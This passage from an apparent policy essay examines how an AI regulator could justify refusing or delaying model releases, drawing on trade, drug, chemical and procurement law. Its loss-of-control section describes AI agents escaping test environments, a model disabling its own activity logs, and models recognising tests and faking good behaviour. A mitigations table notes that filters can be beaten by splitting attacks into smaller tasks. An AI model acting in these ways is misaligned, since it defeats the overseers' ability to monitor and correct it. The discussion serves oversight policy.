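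The similarity has to be in whatever makes the product dangerous. Two models that share the same weights have the same underlying abilities, so a test of one is good evidence about the other unless their safeguards differ. Models trained with similar amounts of computing power may differ a great deal, so a regulator can reasonably use training compute to decide which models to test, but it is a poor reason to block one.

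### Loss of control

The hardest danger to specify is loss of control, in which a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot stop it. A regulator can imagine what an attacker wants and how he might misuse a model to get it, but loss of control may involve no attacker, and the model may do something its developers never considered. The agents that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 are real examples, but the most serious scenarios involve more capable models.

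People who take these scenarios seriously argue that requiring regulators to name the pathway would prevent them from acting on the worst risk. They often compare this to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could predict the moves, he would be as good as the grandmaster. Similarly, officials cannot list every way a system more capable than they are might get around its controls. Developers will also try to close any route that someone describes, so the route that eventually works is likely to be one that nobody described. A regulator that had to describe it first might be able to act only after the disaster.

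Opponents reply that this argument applies to every model. An official could write "this system may escape human control in ways we cannot foresee" about the most advanced model in the world, last year's chatbot, or the product of a company the president disliked. The developer could never disprove it, and a judge could not tell a sincere fear from a pretext. In *EC–Hormones*, the Appellate Body refused to count such a worry as a risk. Scientists can never prove that a substance will not do harm someday, so "theoretical uncertainty" always remains and would justify banning anything.

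The chess comparison also depends on evidence about the opponent. The beginner expects to lose because he knows how strong the grandmaster is and that the grandmaster is trying to win. A regulator would likewise need evidence that an AI model is capable enough to get around its controls and that it might try.

It seems reasonable to require the regulator to identify something about this model that makes disaster more likely, but not to describe how the disaster would happen. For example, it could write: "The model switched off its own activity logs in 6 of 50 tests, and the developer plans to let it run unattended on the servers that store its weights." This doesn't predict what the model would do next, but the developer can respond by checking the six tests, improving the logging or keeping the model away from those servers. The regulator can also test its own reasoning by asking whether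 the same sentence would apply to models it has already allowed. If it would, it is probably a reason to worry about AI in general rather than to stop this release.

A requirement to name a specific harm might prevent the regulator from blocking or delaying a dangerous model that can recognise tests and behave well during them, because the regulator would have no bad behaviour to cite.

### Naming what is not known

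Even then, the regulator could explain why the good results are not reassuring. It might write: "The model showed signs of recognising the test in 40 of 50 runs, so we do not know how it behaves in ordinary use. The developer should repeat the runs using realistic company work, and at least 45 should show no such signs. We will decide within 30 days of receiving the results." The developer could dispute the figure of 40, propose a better test or run the one suggested. Oklo's reactor application failed because the company hadn't supplied information, but an AI regulator could object that the model recognised the test even if the developer had handed over everything it had.

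WTO law has a version of this approach. Under Article 5.7 of the agreement on health and plant measures, a government may restrict imports provisionally, without the usual risk assessment, if it meets four conditions:

- the scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the government bases the restriction on the relevant information it does have;
- it seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment;
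- it reviews the restriction within a reasonable period.

Japan tried to use Article 5.7 as a fallback for its apple restrictions and failed on the first condition. *Japan–Apples* was the first case to address that condition, according to Prevost (2005). Japan argued that scientists still didn't fully understand how fire blight spreads, despite extensive research. The Appellate Body answered that scientific uncertainty differs from insufficient evidence. Evidence is insufficient if it doesn't allow an adequate assessment of the risk. After some 200 years of studies and experience, scientists could assess the risk from apples, and they considered it negligible. But a government could still use Article 5.7 where extensive research had failed to produce reliable results.

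By that standard, the evidence on loss of control may well be insufficient. Researchers have run many tests, but the results may not support an adequate assessment if models can recognise the tests. New evidence can also undermine an old assessment, for example if a model passed its safety tests in March and researchers caught it faking good behaviour in May. According to a WTO news item (2008), the EC read a later ruling in the hormones dispute as requiring judges to take account of genuine uncertainty of this kind.

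Provisional measures tend to last, though. When the Council banned the four antibiotics, it called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider after further research. Instead, the EU ended the use of all the remaining antibiotic growth promoters in 2006. It re-enacted the ban on five of the hormones as a provisional measure in 2003, and that ban is still in place. A deadline for the regulator's next decision would help, particularly if the restriction expired unless the regulator gave fresh reasons to renew it.

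A deadline doesn't help if no existing test could settle the question. Perhaps nobody knows how to build a test that a very capable model cannot recognise as a test. If so, a regulator that demands one is blocking the release indefinitely while appearing to offer a way out. It would be more honest for the regulator to say that models of this kind should stay unreleased until the science improves. That would be a judgement about a whole class of technology, made without evidence that this particular model is dangerous, and a legislature has a much better claim to make it than an agency does.

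## How likely and how grave must the harm be, and compared with what?

A regulator that has named a harm still has to show that the harm is likely enough and bad enough to justify stopping a release. Legislators rarely set a numerical threshold. They write that a risk must be "significant", "unreasonable" or "imminent", and judges have to work out what the word means when a company sues. Several of the American cases that interpreted such words concerned chemicals.

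### Benzene and "significant" risk

Benzene, an industrial solvent, causes leukaemia in workers who breathe enough of it. In 1978, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence of harm at high exposures, but at 10 parts per million the evidence was "sketchy at best", according to the summary in Environmental Law Reporter's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980). OSHA reasoned that nobody had shown any level of a carcinogen to be safe, so the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry.

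The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, in the leading opinion, wrote that OSHA first had to find that workers faced a significant risk at the old limit. OSHA had instead relied on an assumption, and had left companies with the "concededly impossible" task of proving that some level was safe. To show how widely the assumption could apply, Stevens noted that a government institute had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and that OSHA tentatively considered 269 of them proven.

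Stevens wrote that a risk clearly would not be significant if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death. He largely left OSHA to decide where to draw the line within that millionfold range. The agency did not need scientific certainty and could make cautious assumptions, but it had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

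OSHA then did the calculations it had avoided and set the limit at 1 part per million again in 1987, so the demand for a finding delayed a sound rule by seven years. The same demand kept OSHA from lowering exposure limits in cottonseed oil mills. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, medical experts agreed that the dust in the mills had some biological effect, but OSHA found too little evidence that lower limits would reduce a significant risk. The experts recommended monitoring the workers' health, partly to collect the missing evidence.

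An AI regulator can't simply borrow the one-in-a-thousand figure. If 10,000 workers each face that risk of death, about ten will die, and researchers can eventually count the deaths. A one-in-a-thousand chance that a model causes a single disaster that kills 10,000 people also means ten expected deaths, but 999 times out of 1,000 the disaster doesn't happen and nobody learns whether the estimate was right.

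### Lead in petrol and the gravity of the harm

In 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years. The law let it control additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health, and manufacturers argued that this required proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the EPA by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The majority reasoned that danger means the threat of harm, and that a town can be in danger from a hurricane that then misses it. It also held that danger depends on probability and severity together, so a small chance of a grave harm can justify regulation, as can a large chance of a lesser one.

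The manufacturers also wanted the EPA to judge the lead in petrol by itself. But people took in lead from food too, and some children ate flakes of old paint. Once lead is in the blood, its source makes no difference, so the D.C. Circuit let the EPA consider what petrol added to the total.

"Imminent" concerns timing. In a 1972 case about pesticides, the same court said that a hazard was "imminent" if serious harm was substantially likely during the year or two that ordinary proceedings would take, even if there was no crisis. "Unreasonable" works much as it does in negligence law. In a 1977 case about bicycles, the court said that a safety rule is justified if the severity of the injury, weighted by its likelihood, exceeds the harm the rule does to manufacturers and consumers.

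### Enough suspicion to order a test

Regulators can order tests with much weaker evidence than a ban requires. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), Chief Judge Patricia Wald upheld an order to test the industrial chemical 2-ethylhexanoic acid for health effects. The EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical basis for suspecting" an unreasonable risk. It had to have some real grounds for thinking that the chemical was toxic and that people were exposed to it, but it did not have to show that the risk was more likely than not.

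Another appeals court ruled similarly that year on fluoroalkenes, also industrial chemicals. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ausimont U.S.A., Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1988), the EPA had a basis for concern but too little evidence to regulate, and the court accepted that as a reason for the agency to order tests.

A low threshold makes sense when tests cost little compared with a ban. The EPA estimated that testing mesityl oxide, a solvent, would cost between $1.9 million and $2.8 million, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1987). Companies could keep selling a chemical while it was being tested. If an AI regulator orders tests before a release, however, the developer also bears the cost of waiting, which could be hundreds of times larger than the cost of the tests. A more-than-theoretical suspicion of harm seems enough to order tests during a limited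 release, but it may not be enough to delay the release until the results arrive.

### The arithmetic of a refusal and a delay

The bicycle case comes close to stating a formula. A regulator should block a release when

p × L > B

where *p* is the probability that the release causes a harm that would not otherwise happen, *L* is the loss if it does, and *B* is the benefit that people forgo because of the block.

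Suppose a hosted model would bring $4 billion of benefits in the year before something better replaces it, and the regulator fears that it could help someone start an epidemic costing $1 trillion. The break-even probability is $4 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 0.4%. A regulator that puts the chance at 1% expects a loss of $10 billion and should refuse the release. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $1 billion, so the regulator should allow the release.

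A delay is worth considering when the regulator could learn something in the meantime. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a dangerous ability, and that releasing it would carry a 3% chance of a $1 trillion epidemic if it does and no chance otherwise. The overall chance of the epidemic is 0.3% and the expected loss is $3 billion. That is less than the $4 billion benefit of release, so a refusal isn't justified. Three months of testing would cost a quarter of the benefit, or $1 billion, but might reveal whether the model has the ability.

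| Decision | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Release now | $1.0 billion |
| Refuse | $0 |
| Wait three months for a perfect test, and release the model only if it passes | $2.7 billion |
| Wait three months for a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones | $1.9 billion |
| Wait three months, then release the model whatever the test shows | $0 |

The model passes the perfect test nine times out of ten and then brings the remaining $3 billion. It passes the imperfect test 83% of the time, which is worth about $2.5 billion, but the dangerous models this test misses create an expected loss of $0.6 billion. Using the imperfect test is still better than releasing the model at once.

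A regulator may therefore be able to justify a delay when it could not justify a refusal, but it has to name a test whose result would change its decision. In the last row of the table, an official imposes a delay to look careful, and the delay wastes $1 billion.

### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula works poorly when the feared loss is enormous. If a regulator fears the collapse of civilisation and values that loss at $1,000 trillion, the break-even probability for the same model falls to four in a million. An official can always claim that the risk is higher than that, and no experiment could prove him wrong. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks Blaise Pascal out of his wallet by promising an astronomically large reward. A developer can argue for release in the same way, by claiming a tiny chance that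 its model will cure every cancer.

Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. The participants had months to argue with one another and hardly converged. Their estimates also cover all AI through 2100, whereas a regulator would need to know how much of that risk comes from one release.

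The benzene decision suggests one defence: refusing to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size until there is evidence for the probability. A court could require the regulator to point to something it had measured in the model, such as a test result or an incident, before considering the size of the possible disaster. That would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also exclude real dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure. Another defence is to ignore any probability below some floor, perhaps one in 100,000. But small risks accumulate. If a regulator allowed 1,000 releases that each carried that risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1%.

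The formula is still useful because the regulator needs to say only whether the probability is above or below the break-even point, not exactly what it is. If credible estimates for the $4 billion model run from 1% to 5%, all of them support a refusal. If they run from 0.01% to 5%, some support a refusal and others don't, so the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, or on whether a short delay could narrow the range.

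### Marginal risk and foreign availability

The probability in the formula covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk the model adds, so the result depends on what the regulator compares the model with. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this point central to the debate about open-weight models in their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which examined how much risk such models add compared with closed models or older tools such as search engines. Under their method, an analyst identifies the threat, estimates the risk and the defences that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states any assumptions. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. They concluded that for many threats, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, there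 was too little evidence to say how much risk open models added. Because they were writing about much weaker models than those of 2026, their conclusion is less reliable now than their method.

Companies built the same comparison into their safety frameworks. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework used two baselines. To decide whether a model had reached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI compared the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. It could also relax its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Meta's 2025 framework reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which is a very demanding test of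 marginal risk.

Export control officials have asked a similar question since the Cold War, because a control achieves little if the buyer can get the same thing elsewhere. Under American rules, "foreign availability" exists when a non-US source can actually supply the country concerned with an item of comparable quality, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. In 1989, the Commerce Department lifted controls on sales of some desktop computers to the Soviet bloc because other countries were making comparable machines. The law also let the president keep a control for national security reasons despite foreign availability. Anthropic made much the same argument when it reported that weaker models, one of them Chinese, could do what the government feared from Fable 5.

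### When each release raises the baseline

Critics object that a marginal-risk test lets danger build up in small steps. In the invented trial, novices succeeded 20% of the time with only the internet, and the law allowed a model to add up to 10 percentage points. Suppose six developers release models in turn, each raising the success rate by 5 points over the best model already available. Novices would then succeed half the time, and the regulator would have had no reason to stop any of the releases. Each developer could truthfully say that its model made little difference, much as the makers of lead additives could point to the lead in food.

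A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses one when it compares risk with the tools available in 2021. California's SB 53 partly does too, because it lets a developer argue that information is already available in a textbook, but not that it is available from a rival's chatbot. But a fixed baseline can also lead a regulator to block a model that is no more dangerous than what anyone can already download, which deprives the public of the model's benefits without making them safer.

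The regulator should probably base the comparison on what it can still control. It has to accept any model whose weights are already public as part of the baseline, but it can still restrict a rival's hosted service. If two companies plan to launch equally dangerous services in the same week, neither should be able to defend itself by pointing to the other, because the regulator could stop both. It would have to treat them alike, since stopping only one would hurt that company without protecting anyone. This approach also counts against releasing the weights of a very capable model, because the release would raise the baseline for every later decision.

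Before the EPA could prohibit a petrol additive, it had to find that the likely replacement would not endanger health to the same or a greater degree, as the D.C. Circuit noted. An AI regulator could reasonably face the same duty, because the public may be worse off if the regulator removes a well-guarded service and its users move to a downloaded model with no filter.

### How long would a block matter?

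The answer depends partly on how soon a comparable open-weight model will appear. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the best open-weight model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 with the history of the best models overall. The open models were four months behind on average, if an open model counts as having caught up once the older model is no longer significantly better. The lag is six months if the open model has to score higher.

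Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag for hacking in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was the leading open model tested. On short hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model nearly seven months older, although AISI treats those simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that it matched a four-month-old model on hacking, but a six-month-old one overall.

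Some people think the lag has almost disappeared. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which beat Fable 5 in a comparison of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites and apps), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

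The two governments' testers found a much larger gap in hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a browser engine, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models averaged 20 successes. A regulator that fears cyberattacks should therefore measure the lag in hacking and pay little attention to website design rankings.

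The measured lags may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. It also acknowledges that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking.

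If the regulator refuses the $4 billion model for a year, and an equally capable open model appears after roughly six months, the refusal prevents only about half of the expected loss. The break-even probability doubles to 0.8%. But people would also get some of the benefits from the open model, so the refusal costs them less than $4 billion. If they got all the benefits for the second six months, the break-even would return to 0.4%, because a year-long refusal would then do about as much good and as much damage as a six-month one.

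A three-month delay is shorter than the lag and could be quite valuable. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Defenders need that time. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. But defenders can use the time only if they have the model. A delay that gives it to vetted partners first, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, makes better use of the lag than an order that withholds the model from defenders too.

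The regulator's decision may also change the lag. Developers of open models can train them on the answers of closed ones, so keeping a closed model from the public might slow its imitators. But a long block also gives them time to overtake it. Developers of open models may sometimes choose to wait as well. In August, Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An American regulator cannot rely on them to do so, and the White House's voluntary review did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

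AISI tested only hacking and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. To block a model because it might help someone build a biological weapon, a regulator would need a separate estimate of how soon an open model could provide the same help.

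## Must the regulator weigh mitigations and say why they fall short?

A model that is too dangerous to release as the developer proposes may be acceptable with a better filter or fewer users. A law could require the regulator to consider the mitigations the developer offers, to propose others, or to explain why no mitigation would be enough. The last duty is by far the hardest to meet, because officials who can read a developer's safety plan in a week can't easily rule out every possible plan.

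### Refusal letters for drugs and devices

When the FDA decides not to approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter". Under section 314.110 of its regulations, the letter must describe all the specific deficiencies the agency has identified. "When possible", the FDA also recommends what the company might do to get the application approved, such as running another trial. If the data are plainly inadequate, the FDA may send the letter before it has inspected the factory or reviewed the label, so the company may learn of further problems later.

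Section 814.44 sets similar rules for high-risk medical devices, such as artificial heart valves. If the FDA believes it could approve a device with specific extra information or conditions, it tells the company what they are. Otherwise, it sends a "not approvable" letter that describes the deficiencies and, "where practical", identifies the measures that would make the application approvable.

The FDA therefore has a limited duty to propose solutions. The limits matter because sometimes nobody at the agency knows what would make a product safe enough. The company still has to show that the suggested change works, and the FDA doesn't have to rule out every other change.

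### Approval with conditions

The FDA can also approve a dangerous drug on condition that the company controls who gets it. Section 355-1 of title 21 of the U.S. Code lets the agency require special training for doctors, certification for pharmacies, laboratory tests before each prescription, or a register of patients. These conditions must be proportionate to a specific serious risk and not "unduly burdensome on patient access". Within 30 days of imposing them, the FDA must publish an explanation of how they will reduce the risk.

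Thalidomide returned to use under safety restrictions. In 1998, the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, although it was known to cause birth defects. Doctors, pharmacists and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take regular pregnancy tests.

Tysabri, a multiple sclerosis drug, is a closer parallel to Fable 5. Its makers suspended sales in February 2005, three months after its approval, because some patients had developed a rare and often fatal brain infection. The FDA let it back on the market in 2006, but only through registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres that checked patients for symptoms. The infection risk remained, but officials judged that patients with few other options could reasonably accept it.

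These programmes work because a drug passes through a doctor and a pharmacist, who can refuse to supply it. A developer that hosts its own model can also refuse a user, but it usually knows much less about that user than a doctor knows about a patient.

### E-cigarettes: refusals without reading the marketing plans

A company that wants to sell a new e-cigarette in the United States must show the FDA that doing so is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the benefit to smokers who might switch against the risk that teenagers might start. The FDA had told companies that their plans for keeping products away from teenagers would be important, but it then refused many flavoured products without evaluating those plans, for the sake of efficiency. It said that it knew of no sales restrictions that had reduced teenage use enough.

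Two of the companies, Triton and Vapetasia, won in the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans. In April 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously set that judgment aside in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*. It held that the FDA had not unlawfully changed its position on scientific evidence, comparisons between flavours, or device types, because the refusals were sufficiently consistent with its earlier guidance.

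The Supreme Court did not decide whether the FDA was allowed to ignore the marketing plans, so the case does not give regulators permission to ignore mitigations, although it is sometimes described that way. The Court assumed that ignoring the plans was an error and considered only how the Fifth Circuit had decided that the error mattered. The Fifth Circuit had read an earlier banking case, *Calcutt v. FDIC*, as excusing an agency's error only where the law would have required the same decision anyway. The Supreme Court held that this reading was too broad and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether the error mattered.

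Other appeals courts had already disagreed about how much the omission mattered. The Eleventh Circuit set aside similar refusals in 2022 because the FDA had not considered the plans. The D.C. Circuit upheld refusals that year because the companies had not shown how their plans differed from ones the FDA had found inadequate.

The D.C. Circuit's approach would be fairly easy to apply to AI. If a developer offers the same kind of filter that testers have just defeated on a rival's model, the regulator may not need to test it at length. But the regulator would have to examine a new kind of filter to know that it would fail.

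### Asbestos and the duty to try everything milder

In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer. Under the law at the time, the agency had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would protect people adequately. The law listed the options, from a complete ban down to warning labels and record-keeping.

The Fifth Circuit struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The EPA had dismissed labels and stricter workplace rules, but had calculated costs and benefits only for a ban and for doing nothing more. The court held that the agency should have started with the least burdensome option and worked up to stricter ones, and could not "simply skip several rungs". It also faulted the EPA for paying too little attention to the dangers of substitutes, such as non-asbestos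 brakes.

The court had a reasonable point about brakes, since a ban that causes more crashes might kill people. But the decision made the EPA's task extremely difficult. The agency had to evaluate each milder option for many products, and a manufacturer could defeat the ban by finding one option it had not studied properly. The EPA did not complete another restriction on an existing chemical under that part of the law until 2019.

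Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016. Under section 2605 of title 15 of the U.S. Code, the EPA must now restrict a chemical enough that it no longer presents an unreasonable risk. The EPA must still consider the costs and benefits of its proposal and of at least one main alternative, and whether feasible substitutes will be available. In 2024, it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies were still importing, and gave some chlorine manufacturers up to 12 years to convert their plants.

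Officials can realistically compare a ban with one or two serious alternatives, but they probably can't rule out every alternative, particularly for a product that changes as quickly as an AI model. The consumer product rules still require the CPSC to choose the least burdensome adequate measure.

### Foreign investment: bargaining before a ban

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of officials from several departments, can examine whether a foreign company's proposed purchase of an American one threatens national security. The committee may negotiate or impose conditions, such as keeping foreign staff out of a sensitive laboratory. It can accept conditions only if it determines that they resolve the security concerns, considering whether they will be effective and whether officials can verify and monitor compliance.

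If the committee isn't satisfied, the president can prohibit the deal. He needs "credible evidence" that the buyer might threaten national security, and must conclude that other laws don't give him adequate power to deal with the threat. He doesn't have to find that every possible agreement would fail. The courts cannot review his findings.

The TikTok case shows how officials can explain why they rejected a proposed agreement. In 2022, TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, offered a draft of about 90 pages under which the American company Oracle would store users' data and inspect the app's source code. Officials replied that some data would still reach China, and that they did not trust ByteDance to comply and lacked the resources to check. The source code had about two billion lines, and Oracle estimated that reviewing it would take three years. Congress eventually passed a law requiring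 ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban, and the courts upheld it.

The third reason would often apply to AI. A developer might promise that its model will refuse to help with biological weapons, but a regulator would need a way to check that promise under realistic conditions. Distrust is a weaker reason, because an official can claim to distrust any company, but it is more convincing if the company has broken an earlier promise.

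Negotiations can also show that a refusal depended on who was in office. President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel in January 2025. The companies sued, complaining that officials had barely engaged with the safeguards they had offered. That June, President Trump approved the purchase with a security agreement and a special share that gave the government a veto over some decisions. If the new terms removed the danger, Biden's officials could have asked for them.

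### The Pentagon and "less intrusive measures"

Two American laws come close to imposing the heaviest duty, and in 2026 the Pentagon invoked both against Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", which let him exclude it from sensitive military systems.

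Section 3252 of title 10 and section 4713 of title 41 of the U.S. Code both required Hegseth to determine in writing that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Section 3252 also required him to tell congressional committees which measures he had considered and why they were unavailable. His letter under section 3252 repeated the statutory phrase, as did his notice under section 4713, which Anthropic (2026) quoted when it challenged the designation in Washington.

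Judge Rita Lin decided that repeating the phrase was not enough. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 27, 2026) set aside the section 3252 designation. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Neither the memo nor Hegseth's six identical notices to Congress discussed any milder measure. Michael later told the court that the department had considered alternatives, but he didn't say which. Lin inferred that Hegseth had stated the required conclusion without doing the reasoning behind it.

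The Pentagon had obvious alternatives to discuss. It could have used its ordinary purchasing powers to remove Claude from its systems, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help. The Pentagon and its contractors also already tested each new model before using it, and nobody explained why those tests would fail to detect sabotage by Anthropic. The government argued in court that ending its own contracts would not keep Anthropic out as a subcontractor, but Michael had not mentioned this in his memo, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules seemed to cover subcontractors too.

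The government also argued that any procedural errors were harmless because Hegseth was committed to his decision. Lin answered that an error is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on the procedure or the result, and that Hegseth might have changed his mind with fuller information. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so the company would have won even if Hegseth had listed alternatives.

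Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under section 4713. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. Anthropic argued that the designation had branded it a threat to national security, which ordinary contract cancellations would not have done. The judges thought cancelling the contracts for the same stated reasons would have damaged its reputation just as much. They also noted that its valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion.

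The laws define the risk differently, which explains part of the split. Section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while Section 4713 covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation included training Claude to decline certain tasks, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant hostile or deceptive manipulation. She wrote that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

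Both laws have essentially the same requirement about less intrusive measures. Lin looked for evidence that Hegseth had weighed the alternatives, while the D.C. Circuit's majority seems to have asked whether his choice was reasonable. The second test is much easier for the government to meet, because its lawyers can supply good reasons for a decision that nobody thought through at the time.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear it. Morse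 based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample. In the meantime, the section 4713 designation remains in force, while Lin's ruling permanently blocks the other designation, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

Both cases concern what the Pentagon and its contractors may buy, not whether Anthropic may release a model. The Pentagon can switch to a rival, so it loses relatively little by cutting Anthropic off completely. A regulator that blocks a release keeps the model from everyone. If courts accepted the same reasoning for blocked releases, a duty to consider milder measures would barely constrain the regulator, because almost any measure short of a ban involves some delay, expense and uncertainty. Legislators could avoid this by requiring the regulator's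 notice to the developer to name the measures it considered.

### The ladder of measures for an AI model

For a hosted model, a regulator has at least six options:

| Measure | What it does | Why it might not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Blocks dangerous requests and answers | Users can split an attack into tasks that look harmless |
| User vetting | Limits dangerous uses to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked | Attackers can use false documents or a legitimate user's account |
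| Staged access | Starts with a small group and expands | The early users may have poor security |
| Monitoring | Detects misuse so that the developer can close the account | The attack may be over before anyone notices |
| Delay | Gives people time to run tests, improve safeguards or fix vulnerable software | Nothing useful may happen in the meantime |
| Refusal | Keeps the model from everyone outside the company | People may be able to get an equally dangerous model elsewhere |

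The order is only a rough guide to how burdensome each measure is. A three-week delay may burden a developer less than a permanent filter that rejects many harmless requests, and users may find identity checks less intrusive than having someone read their conversations. A law that made the regulator work up the list one measure at a time, as the Fifth Circuit required for asbestos, could therefore lead to worse decisions. A better law would require the regulator to consider every measure, in whatever order makes sense.

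The regulator should also consider the measures together, because measures that look inadequate alone might be adequate in combination. The filter in the trial with 40 volunteers blocked 95% of test requests. If the developer closes an attacker's account after three blocked requests, the attacker's chance of getting one through is about 14%. If identity checks also stop four out of five attackers from opening an account, the chance falls to about 3%.

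These figures assume that each attacker gets only one account and that the measures fail independently. A criminal who can get past the filter may also be good at forging documents, so the true figure may be higher. The regulator could check for this by having testers attack all the safeguards at once.

### A model notice

In the notice below, the regulator writes to the developer on July 1 about the hypothetical model that broke into 7 of 20 water-plant control programs.

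> You may not offer the model to the public before September 1. Your current partners may keep using it, and you may also give it to any water company or security firm whose identity you have confirmed by visiting its offices, because access lets these organisations find and fix flaws and we have no evidence that they would misuse it. In our tests, the model broke into 7 of 20 control programs without human help, while the best model already on sale broke into one. A gang without specialist skills could use your model to cut off a town's water for days. Your filter blocked 190 of 200 requests to attack these programs, but only 70 when our testers split the same attacks into smaller coding tasks. You offered to check every user's identity online, but our testers passed the check with false documents in 9 of 50 attempts. You also offered to review suspicious accounts within 24 hours, but each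 successful break-in took the model less than three hours. When we tested these three safeguards together, four of our 50 testers broke into a program before you closed their accounts. The makers of the seven programs need 60 days to fix them, and you expect to finish a better filter in six weeks. We will test the filter within five working days of receiving it. If it blocks at least 190 of 200 new attacks that we have split into smaller tasks, you may release the model at once. We are delaying the release rather than refusing it outright because the repairs and the new filter may reduce the risk enough. You may dispute these findings or propose another measure at any time, and we will answer in writing within five working days. This decision expires on September 1 unless we renew it with new reasons.

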